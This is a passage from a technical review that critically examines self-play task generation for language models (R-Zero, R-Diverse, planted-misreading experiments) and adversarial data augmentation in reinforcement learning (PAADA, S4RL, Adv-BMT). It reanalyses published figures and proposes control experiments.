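| 7 of 8 | 0.109 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

(With 0 or 8 successes the formula is 0 divided by 0. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0.)

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the peak in the middle flatter than the variance suggests. A group with one success in eight has less than half the variance of a group with four, but two thirds of the total advantage. Avoiding success rates near 0 or 1 therefore matters more than hitting one half exactly. A low q also wastes attempts. At q = 0.1, 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no success, and at q = 0.01, 92 per cent do.

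### R-Zero's writer and solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one base model and trained them in turn as writer and solver, on mathematics and without any human-written problems. Each round has three steps:

1. The writer proposes problems, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. If a share c of the answers agree with it, the writer's reward is 1 − 2|c − ½|, minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch.
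2. After five updates the writer stays fixed and writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
3. The solver trains on these problems for 15 updates with GRPO, and gets a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the label.

A problem with five matching answers earns the writer 1 before the penalty, one with seven earns 0.6, and one with ten earns nothing.

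As justification for the peak at one half, Huang and colleagues cite a lower bound on the distance between the current solver S and an optimal one S*:

$$D_{KL}(S\,\|\,S^*)\ \ge\ \frac{q(1-q)}{2\beta^2}$$

where β is the strength of a regularisation term. The argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose S* is the usual optimum, which maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from S. The distance is then exactly

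$$\log\bigl(1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}\bigr)-\frac{q}{\beta}$$

For large β this does peak near q = 1/2. For β = 0.1 it peaks at q ≈ 0.1, and at q = 1/2 it is 4.3, well below the 12.5 that the bound would require. So a solver may have most to learn from tasks it rarely solves, although in practice it rarely samples a success on them to learn from.

In experiments, solvers do better when the writer is rewarded for tasks of medium difficulty. *SPICE* (2025) compares four rewards for the writer. The solver averaged 40.7 with the reward from Absolute Zero, an earlier method that gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks the solver still sometimes solves. It averaged 43.6 with R-Zero's reward, and did best with one based on the variance in the solver's results.

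*R-Zero* raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. According to the project page, the solver scored 44.4 when trained on problems from an untrained writer and 48.1 after the first full round, so the last two rounds together added only one point. The 8B model started at 49.2 and scored 51.9 with the untrained writer, 53.4 after one round and 54.7 after three.

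The abstract also reports a gain of 7.54 points on "general-domain" reasoning, but that average includes the mathematics score. In the paper's results, the gain on the three other benchmarks alone is 4.8 points. Removing the filter in step 2 eliminated almost all of this gain (the average was 26.7, compared with 26.3 for the untrained model and 31.2 for full R-Zero), but lowered the mathematics average by less than two points.

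### When the common answer is wrong

R-Zero measures the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, which equals the success rate q only if that answer is right. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 36, but five of the solver's ten answers are 42, two are 36 and the rest are scattered. The label is then 42, the writer earns the full reward, and the solver learns to answer 42 more often and 36 less often. This is the wrong-label failure again, except that the label is wrong from the start instead of becoming outdated after an alteration. An ambiguous problem that splits the solver's answers can also earn the writer as much reward as a difficult one.

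Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from larger models, which they treated as correct. The results for the 4B model, with a comparison run in which a single model played both roles, were:

| Round | Maths average | Correct labels (GPT-4o) | Correct labels (Gemini) | Maths average, single model | Correct labels, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
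| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The two checks used different samples and disagree about the level, but both show a steep fall. Harder problems are one likely cause. The solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of the first round's problems correctly, 53 per cent of the second's and 47 per cent of the third's. (The untrained base model scored 48, 52.5 and 44 on the same sets, so the rise in difficulty is less regular than these figures suggest. Each set had 200 problems.)

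Surprisingly, the solver kept improving when half of its labels were wrong. This may be partly because a wrong label can still reward a sound method with a small mistake at the end, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Why training stops helping

The 4B model's score dropped by 2.6 points in the fourth round. Smaller models declined sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. Label accuracy also fell, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the smallest model began to decline with 70.6 per cent of its labels correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8 per cent. They suspect that the models declined because training only on self-generated data reduced diversity. Their comparison rules out a single accuracy threshold for all models, but small models may tolerate fewer wrong labels than large ones, so falling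 accuracy could still be the main cause.

Their suspicion has better support from a later experiment in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which found that R-Zero's problems became more repetitive even as the repetition penalty they received fell. The penalty compares only the wording of problems within one batch. The model that writes the problems can therefore reuse last round's problems, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels, without being penalized.

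Their version translates every problem into a short program that would solve it and compares the programs, including those from earlier rounds. The writer loses part of its reward for similar problems. Earlier problems also make up 30 per cent of the solver's training data, to keep it from forgetting what it has learned. With these changes the 4B model reached 50.7 on the mathematics benchmarks after three rounds and 52.6 after five, whereas R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three.

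R-Diverse still takes its labels from a majority vote, so wrong labels alone cannot explain why R-Zero stops improving, unless more varied problems also get better labels. However, the benefit from the last two rounds was rather narrow. More than half of the extra mathematics score came from two sets of competition problems, and scores on two of the three general benchmarks fell slightly. The five rounds also include only 75 updates of the solver, so it is unclear whether the method would keep improving it in a much longer run.

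### Answers from a program

A program can supply the labels instead of a vote. Absolute Zero does this with code, and *Tempo-Zero* (2026) does it for questions about videos. *Tempo-Zero* uses the program underlying each scene to compute both whether a question is valid and the reward for an answer, without a vote or a model as judge.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested how much self-play fixes by giving Qwen3-4B-Base known errors. In one experiment, they trained the model to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote a task in words, along with a program to compute the answer, and attempted the task eight times. If between one and seven attempts matched the program's answer, the model trained on those attempts.

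The model's program ran correctly but contained the same misreading. In the first round of one run, this was true of all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer on at most 3 per cent of test samples. When a copy of the model without the planted error wrote the program instead, the rate was between 23 and 58 per cent in four runs, and one of them reached 88 per cent after six rounds. This second set-up needs a model already known to be free of the error, so it is closer to learning from a teacher than to learning alone.

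Correct answers were not always enough to remove a planted error. The researchers also taught the model to count from zero, so that it took "the third smallest" to mean the fourth, a mistake it made in at least 99 per cent of samples. In the first round of one run, the copy without the planted error supplied the correct answer for 395 of 428 such tasks, but the filter discarded nearly all of these tasks because the solver hardly ever produced that answer. In one six-round run the error barely changed, though in another run it began to decline after a slow start. The filter therefore undermines an adversarial generator, which should find the mistakes that the solver always makes.

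Training on answers obtained by running the code reduced the model's mistakes about the code itself. The base model often rounded 54.5 to 55, whereas Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, giving 54. It also made mistakes in division with negative numbers. After training, both errors occurred on between 4 and 19 per cent of the questions where they matter.

Some corrections produced new errors. In the list 3, 5, 7, 9, three numbers are "at most 7", but the model with the planted misreading counts two. If the limit is 8, which is not in the list, both readings give three. After the correction, the model increasingly included the next number above such a missing limit, here 9, and answered four. Its count was too high in 18 to 38 per cent of such samples. The writer had hardly ever produced a task with a missing limit (4 of 10,924), so training included almost no tasks that could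 correct the new error. When the researchers explicitly asked for such tasks, the writer with the planted error produced none in the 2,061 attempts that they could check. These results come from one small model and two artificial misreadings, but a writer that shares the solver's blind spots is a plausible problem for any method that uses one model for both roles.

*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) has a more openly adversarial design. The writer receives a Haskell program and writes a second one, along with either a formal proof that the two always behave alike or an input on which they differ. The writer loses if the proof or input fails a check, and otherwise wins when the solver misjudges the pair. Rewarding the writer for the solver's failures is safe here because the check guarantees the label. The writer may still produce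 pairs that the solver always gets wrong, so the difficulty of the training data has to be chosen separately. *J-Zero* (2026) also rewards its writer more when the solver scores badly, but separately selects training tasks by the variance of the scores.

### Documents and human-written problems

Few subjects have a program that can check every answer. In SPICE, the writer instead reads a passage from a large collection of documents and takes both the question and the answer from it. The solver sees only the question. *WIST* (2026) does the same with web pages, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on a search engine. Taking answers from outside the model removes the need for a majority vote, but the answers can repeat mistakes in the sources.

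*LongZero* (2026), which trains models on long texts, reports that the questions the solver always failed were often defective, for instance because two documents gave different values for the same thing. LongZero keeps a question as soon as it has received one correct and one incorrect answer. Only 17.7 per cent of the questions written by one 4B model passed this filter, and 13.1 per cent of those written by an 8B model.

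*INFUSER* (2026) argues against using the success rate as a target. A solver may get a question right half the time because it is guessing at an obscure fact, and practising that question may not improve anything else. INFUSER therefore aims to reward the writer for data that improve the solver, which is closer to the real goal but much harder to measure.

Human-written problems are another source of reliable labels. Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model on human-labelled mathematics problems, on R-Zero's problems and on a mixture. The average scores over ten benchmarks were 45.0, 44.3 and 45.7 respectively. The mixture was best on six of the ten, but two thirds of its lead over human data alone came from one benchmark, AIME 2024. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human data worked better than mixing, and scored 2.35 points higher than human data alone. *Guided Self-Evolving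 LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the writer human problems as examples, and trains the solver on both human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty.

### Distractions without an adversary

These task generators all adapt to the solver. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found a gain from much simpler changes for language-model agents, which act over many steps. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one text environment and tested it in others. The environments were online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld).

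Training in one environment often made the agent worse in the others. Training in environments with long descriptions and long plans seemed to reduce performance less, so Liu and colleagues lengthened the descriptions in half of the trajectories with text irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a monitor. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate in the environments the agent had not trained in. Start A is a model after brief training on WebShop, and start B also had supervised training on examples from three of the environments.

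| Start and training environment | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| A, WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| A, Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| B, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| B, WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| B, Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

(The averages for start A leave out SciWorld, where success was close to zero.) The distractions helped in all six cases, but none of the averages returned to its level before training. They reduced a loss of skill and did not, on average, add new skill. The gain also varied between environments. From start A, success on Sokoban fell slightly with the distractions, and WebShop provided most of the improvement. (Liu and colleagues report relative gains of 33, 36 and 43 per cent for start A, but their success rates work out at 20, 22 and 30 per cent.)

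This kind of gain is therefore possible without an adversary. The study doesn't show whether an adversary would increase it, because Liu and colleagues did not test distractions chosen to confuse the agent. They found that too little extra text had no effect and too much made the tasks hard to learn, so even harmless distractions need a limit. A search for the most damaging text would need a stricter limit, because it could easily produce a false description of the task rather than a distraction, such as "the apple is already sliced".

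## Test whether generalisation improved

A policy can play new levels better after adversarial training even if the adversary contributed nothing. Irrelevant text helped language-model agents without any adversary, and mixreg improves play on new Procgen levels by blending ordinary images. To find out whether searching for the policy's weaknesses is worthwhile, we need comparison runs that could show the search to be useless or harmful.

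### Training runs to compare

PAADA has two ingredients, altered pictures and mixup, so a fair test needs at least six kinds of run:

| Altered pictures | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain PPO | PPO with PAADA's mixup |
| Random changes | Noise alone | Noise with mixup |
| Adversarial changes | PAADA | PAADA with mixup |

The random changes must be as large as the adversarial ones. A program can run the search, measure how far it moved an image, and move the original the same distance in a random direction. This is a weak control because a Procgen image has 12,288 numbers, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A small random step typically changes the policy's objective only about 1/111 (1/√12,288) as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

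A stricter control takes the change that the search found for one picture and applies it to another. The change keeps its size and texture but no longer targets the picture it alters. If these transferred changes help as much as PAADA's own, searching separately for every state wastes computation. But the transferred changes may still be partly adversarial. Korkmaz cites earlier work in which policies were vulnerable in the same directions across many states.

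Procgen can generate as many levels as the test needs, so there should be separate sets for training, for choosing w, ν and the mixup weights, and for the final scores. Every method should get the same amount of tuning. The tester should also report returns on the training levels. If these rise as much as the returns on new levels, the policy has learned more but the generalisation gap is the same.

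A few seeds are rarely enough to compare two methods. If returns have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between the two methods' mean returns has a standard error of √(2/n) points with n seeds each. That is 0.82 points for three seeds and 0.45 for ten, so a real advantage of half a point would be hard to detect with either. Averaging over many games makes such an advantage easier to detect.

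"Equal compute" can mean the same number of game steps or the same computing time. Matching game steps tests which method learns more from the same amount of experience. Matching computing time tests whether the up to 50 search steps per state were a good use of the hardware, and this comparison needs a strong baseline. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO generalised significantly better when each layer had two or four times as many channels. The comparison should therefore also include a PPO policy whose larger network uses the computing time that PAADA spends on searching.

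This test needs a manageable amount of compute. According to Cobbe and colleagues, a standard PPO run takes about 24 GPU-hours in the hard mode (200 million steps) and about 3 in the easy mode (25 million steps). Six kinds of run on 16 games with five seeds each make 480 runs, which would take 1,440 GPU-hours in the easy mode or 11,520 in the hard mode, plus compute for the searches. A first trial on four games in the easy mode would take 360 GPU-hours plus the searches.

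The tester should decide before training which results would count as failure. For PAADA, I suggest including any result where random or misdirected changes do as well as the adversary's on new levels, since the adversary is then unnecessary. I would also include PAADA doing worse than plain PPO on those levels, which would mean the adversary is harmful.

### Scores on four games

Zhang and Guo ran four of these six kinds of training, if mixreg counts as the run with mixup alone. They used StarPilot (a shooter), Dodgeball, Climber (a platform game) and FruitBot, in which a robot steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit. The training-level share f was 1, 0.5 or 0.25, which means 500, 250 or 125 levels. These are the mean returns on test levels:

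| Game and f | PPO | mixreg | PAADA | PAADA with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber, 1 | 3.74 | 5.31 | 4.79 | 6.79 |
| Dodgeball, 1 | 3.70 | 5.64 | 4.24 | 5.48 |
| FruitBot, 1 | 11.58 | 14.12 | 13.19 | 14.89 |
| StarPilot, 1 | 3.94 | 7.67 | 5.74 | 8.09 |
| Climber, 0.5 | 4.14 | 4.72 | 4.87 | 5.09 |
| Dodgeball, 0.5 | 1.64 | 4.93 | 2.53 | 4.23 |
| FruitBot, 0.5 | −0.55 | 9.66 | 5.26 | 11.13 |
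| StarPilot, 0.5 | 2.85 | 3.98 | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Climber, 0.25 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.64 | 2.08 |
| Dodgeball, 0.25 | 1.12 | 2.10 | 1.82 | 2.38 |
| FruitBot, 0.25 | −1.90 | 2.48 | 1.19 | 4.02 |
| StarPilot, 0.25 | 2.30 | 3.03 | 2.79 | 3.13 |

To average over games with different scales, Procgen uses the normalised return

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

R_min is the return of a policy trained without being able to see the screen, and R_max is roughly the best return possible. In Climber these are 1 and 12.6, so a return of 6.79 becomes 0.50. The averages over the four games are:

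| f | PPO | mixreg | PAADA | PAADA with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

(The raw scores reproduce these averages if R_min for FruitBot is −0.5.)

PAADA without mixup beat PPO in all 12 comparisons, the most consistent result in the data. But mixreg, which has no adversary, beat PAADA without mixup in nine of the 12, and mixreg's average was clearly higher with 500 and 250 levels. On this evidence, mixing alone is a better choice than adversarial generation alone, and it takes much less compute.

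Combining mixreg with PAADA gave the best average with 500 and 250 levels, but adding the adversary improved on mixreg alone by only 0.04 and 0.02, respectively. The benefits of the two methods also seem to overlap. With 250 levels, mixreg alone scored 0.16 higher than PPO, and PAADA alone scored 0.09 higher. If these gains added up fully, the combination would score about 0.33, but it scored 0.26. With 125 levels, it would score about 0.15, but it scored only 0.09.

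Zhang and Guo write that the combination outperforms mixreg in 12 of 15 cases. Three of the 15 are averages, one of which is a tie. The combination outperforms mixreg in nine of the 12 comparisons on individual games. Even if those comparisons were independent, two equally good methods would produce a result at least this favourable to the combination about 7 per cent of the time.

Mixreg is also not quite the same as PAADA with the adversary switched off, because it pairs steps and picks actions differently. The correct comparison would be PAADA's own mixup with ν = 0, which Zhang and Guo do not report. They report no run with random changes, and they give results for only one augmentation degree (ν = 0.5) and one distance penalty (w = 0.01).

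### Climber decides the trend

With 125 training levels, PAADA combined with mixreg scored 2.08 on Climber, below PPO's 3.05. PAADA alone scored 3.64 and mixreg alone 3.07, so neither method did harm by itself. Perhaps blending makes the altered images misleading when there are few levels to learn from. The low score may also be the result of one unlucky run.

This single game has a large effect on the averages. The table shows the lead of PAADA with mixup over mixreg, calculated from the raw scores:

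| f | Lead over four games | Lead without Climber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 0.25 | −0.003 | 0.025 |

Across all four games, the adversary's contribution shrinks as levels become scarcer and disappears in the hardest setting. If Climber is excluded, the contribution grows as levels become scarcer. Both trends are small, and four games are too few to tell which is real. Repeating the Climber runs with several seeds would be the easiest way to learn more.

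PAADA's scores come only from games with a large generalisation gap. All four games are among the six that Wang and colleagues used for most of their mixreg experiments. Wang and colleagues picked those six at random from 11 games, after excluding three without a large gap and two more, Maze and Heist, where PPO did about as well as random play. They also tested mixreg on the other ten games. PAADA's scores don't cover Maze, where a small repainted patch can make the recorded move wrong.

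### A weak baseline and an uninformative spread

In two of the four games, PPO trained on 125 levels scored below R_min, the score of a policy that cannot see the screen. It scored 1.12 in Dodgeball, where R_min is 1.5, and −1.90 in FruitBot, where R_min is −0.5. This can happen when a policy has memorised its training levels and reacts wrongly to unfamiliar images, but it makes PPO a weak baseline. With 250 levels, FruitBot alone accounts for 57 per cent of PAADA's average lead over PPO.

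The 500-level setting matches the standard Procgen test, so this PPO's scores should agree with earlier ones if it performed as well as it should have. Cobbe and colleagues and Wang and colleagues published their test returns as curves without exact values, so the scores can only be compared roughly by eye. Wang and colleagues state that they could reproduce the original PPO results, but Zhang and Guo make no such statement.

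The amount of training is also unclear. The paper describes collecting one trajectory of 256 steps from each training level in each of 3,054 epochs. Taken literally, this gives 391 million steps with 500 levels but 98 million with 125. Lower scores with fewer levels would then be partly due to less training. But a standard run of 200 million steps, with 256 games in parallel, takes 3,052 updates, almost exactly the reported number of epochs, so the experiments may have used the standard set-up for every f.

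Their account of the test levels has a similar problem. They say they do not limit the levels used for testing, but also that they test on "the total m=500 levels", which they believe to be all that a game can generate. If so, the policies trained on 500 levels were not tested on any new ones. The first description is probably right, since Procgen has a setting for unlimited levels, but the results for f = 1 measure generalisation only if the test included new levels.

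The published standard deviations are of little help in judging whether a difference between methods is due to chance. For Climber with 500 levels, the combination scored 6.79 ± 0.59 and mixreg scored 5.31 ± 0.57. These deviations are over the last 100 test epochs, so they measure how much the test return fluctuated near the end of training, not how much the result would vary between seeds. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds. PPO scored 4.14 on Climber with 250 levels and 3.74 with 500. Fewer levels should not make a policy better, so differences of 0.4 may well be chance.

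### Gradient steps against random noise

*S4RL* (Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg, 2021) includes the missing comparison with random noise, but for a related problem. (This is a different Sinha from the one whose work led to PAADA's distance penalty.) The paper tests seven ways to alter states in fixed datasets of robot movements. Its base algorithm, conservative Q-learning, estimates the value of each action and lowers the estimates for actions outside the data. *S4RL* adds two altered versions of every state and averages the value estimates over them.

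The adversarial version moves the state by one gradient step:

$$\tilde s=s+\varepsilon\,\nabla_s J_Q(\pi(s))$$

J_Q is the objective for the value function, and ε sets the size of the step, which is meant to follow the direction in which the value estimate changes most. The method resembles PAADA but is milder, because it takes one step instead of up to 50 and does not search for a low return.

On 12 D4RL datasets, with five seeds each, the average score was 49.96 without augmentation and 61.6 with adversarial steps. Mixup between successive states averaged 56.73. The average given for Gaussian noise was 60.57, although its 12 scores actually average 61.07. Noise therefore achieved almost the entire gain without using a gradient, and it beat the adversarial steps on five of the 12 datasets.

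The result was different on seven harder tasks in which simulated robot arms push, lift or place objects. The base algorithm succeeded in 35 per cent of trials on average, compared with 51 per cent with noise and 62 per cent with adversarial steps. Adversarial steps did best on all seven tasks. Sinha and colleagues expected this kind of advantage in states with many dimensions, where random noise rarely changes the state in a direction that matters. By the same reasoning, an adversary should be even more useful for pictures with 12,288 numbers, provided the labels stay correct.

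They also varied the size of the changes on five of these tasks, an experiment missing for PAADA. Without augmentation, the average success rate on the five was 39.2 per cent.

| Size setting | Random noise | Adversarial steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| 0.001 | 51.8% | 58.2% |
| 0.0001 | 54.2% | 66.8% |

Both methods clearly over-deviated at the largest setting, where they did worse than no augmentation. The adversarial steps did best at the smallest setting, so an even smaller step might do better. The same setting can produce different distances in the two columns, because the length of an adversarial step also depends on the gradient. But the adversarial steps at 0.0001 beat every noise setting on all five tasks, so a poor choice of noise level does not explain their lead.

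Mixing did better than adversarial changes in Procgen, where mixreg outperformed PAADA, but in *S4RL* adversarial steps did better than mixup. One likely reason is that *S4RL* blends only successive states of one robot, which adds little variety, whereas mixreg can blend different levels. *S4RL* also tested its policies in the same environment that had produced the data, so its results show that adversarial steps can make better use of a dataset, but not that they improve play in new environments.

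### Disturbances that the training did not use

Korkmaz's objection, that adversarial training can make a policy more vulnerable to plain changes of the picture, rests on a comparison of ordinary Atari policies with policies from two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\ -c\Bigr\}$$

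Here a* is the action with the highest estimated value in the original picture, and B(s) contains all pictures within a small distance of that picture. The penalty falls as the estimated value of a* rises above that of every other action throughout B(s), until the gap reaches c. RADIAL is designed to achieve the same result using calculated upper and lower bounds on the values. Neither method trains the policy to handle pictures outside B(s).

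The clearest evidence for the objection comes from varying the strength of each disturbance. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse but hardly affected the ordinary one. The ordinary policy also did better under contrast changes, rotation and compression artefacts over a wide range of strengths.

A second set of results, at one fixed strength per disturbance, is less favourable to the objection. It covers six disturbances in BankHeist and Pong and gives the share of the attainable score that each policy lost. Most disturbances were so strong that every policy lost nearly everything, which leaves little to compare. The only four differences larger than 5 percentage points all favour adversarial training. Blurring the picture in BankHeist cost the SA-DDQN policy 0.3 per cent of its score and the ordinary policy 98 per cent.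 (The BankHeist scores of 2 under rotation and 15 under attack come from ordinary policies, so they show that plain changes can be as harmful as an attack, not that adversarial training made matters worse.)

Korkmaz explains the pattern by spatial frequency. Attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, while changes in brightness and perspective alter its broad features, so a policy trained against one may remain vulnerable to the other. The resistance to blur fits this explanation, since blur affects fine detail. But compression artefacts also affect fine detail, and the adversarially trained policies had no advantage against them.

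These results may not fully apply to PAADA. SA-DDQN and RADIAL change the loss to keep the policy's decisions stable, whereas PAADA trains on altered pictures with recorded actions and rewards. None of the experiments used new levels. Still, PAADA's distance penalty favours small patches over changes to the whole picture, so the search probably produces few overall changes in brightness. Changing the brightness would therefore be a good way to test PAADA, at several strengths because the conclusion can reverse from one strength to another.

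The later paper *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that certified adversarial training limits generalisation, but it relies on these same experiments, so it is not independent support. More recent results with other adversaries look better. AD-RRL kept its nominal performance and was more robust to many changes in physics, and Schott and colleagues made policies robust to a range of attack strengths by adapting the strength during training. Neither study tested ordinary changes to images, so they do not answer the objection directly.

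### Eight seeds in driving

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adv-BMT*, came closer to a complete test. Their generator first places an additional vehicle in a collision with the policy's car and then predicts backwards how it could have got there. They paired each of 500 recorded Waymo scenes with one such collision scene and trained driving policies for a million steps, with eight seeds per method. The policies then drove in 100 other recorded scenes and in 100 adversarial versions of those scenes. The comparison included CAT, STRIVE and SEAL, a newer generator that builds on CAT. The table gives collision rates:

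| Training scenes | Recorded test scenes | Adversarial test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 14 ± 2% | 30 ± 2% |
| Recorded and CAT | 14 ± 2% | 29 ± 2% |
| Recorded and STRIVE | 13 ± 3% | 29 ± 4% |
| Recorded and SEAL | 12 ± 2% | 31 ± 1% |
| Recorded and Adv-BMT | 11 ± 2% | 25 ± 5% |

The recorded test scenes matter most because no generator had altered them. On these scenes, Adv-BMT reduced collisions by 3 percentage points. The share of the route completed rose slightly, from 72 to 73 per cent, so the policy did not avoid collisions by stopping. SEAL reduced collisions by 2 points, STRIVE by 1 and CAT not at all. All four generators supplied the same number of extra scenes, so the number of scenes does not seem to explain the gain. However, Adv-BMT reduced collisions by only 1 point more than SEAL.

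The 3-point difference could be due to chance, depending on what the ± values represent. If they are standard deviations across seeds, the difference is about three times its standard error. If they are standard errors, the difference is about equal to its standard error and could easily be noise.

The adversarial test scenes came from Adv-BMT's own generator, which gives the policies trained with it an advantage. A fairer test would also include scenes from the other generators. In a further experiment, CAT and Adv-BMT adapted their scenes to the policy's recent driving. Policies trained this way collided in 10 per cent of the recorded scenes with CAT and 9 per cent with Adv-BMT, and in 22 per cent of the adversarial scenes with either generator. Adapting CAT's scenes to the current policy made more difference than switching from CAT to Adv-BMT, the newer generator.

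CAT's results also show why one study is not enough. CAT with fixed scenes brought no improvement in recorded traffic here, but a version that adapted to the policy during training reduced crashes in Mei and colleagues' experiments. Both studies used the same simulator and the same source of recordings.
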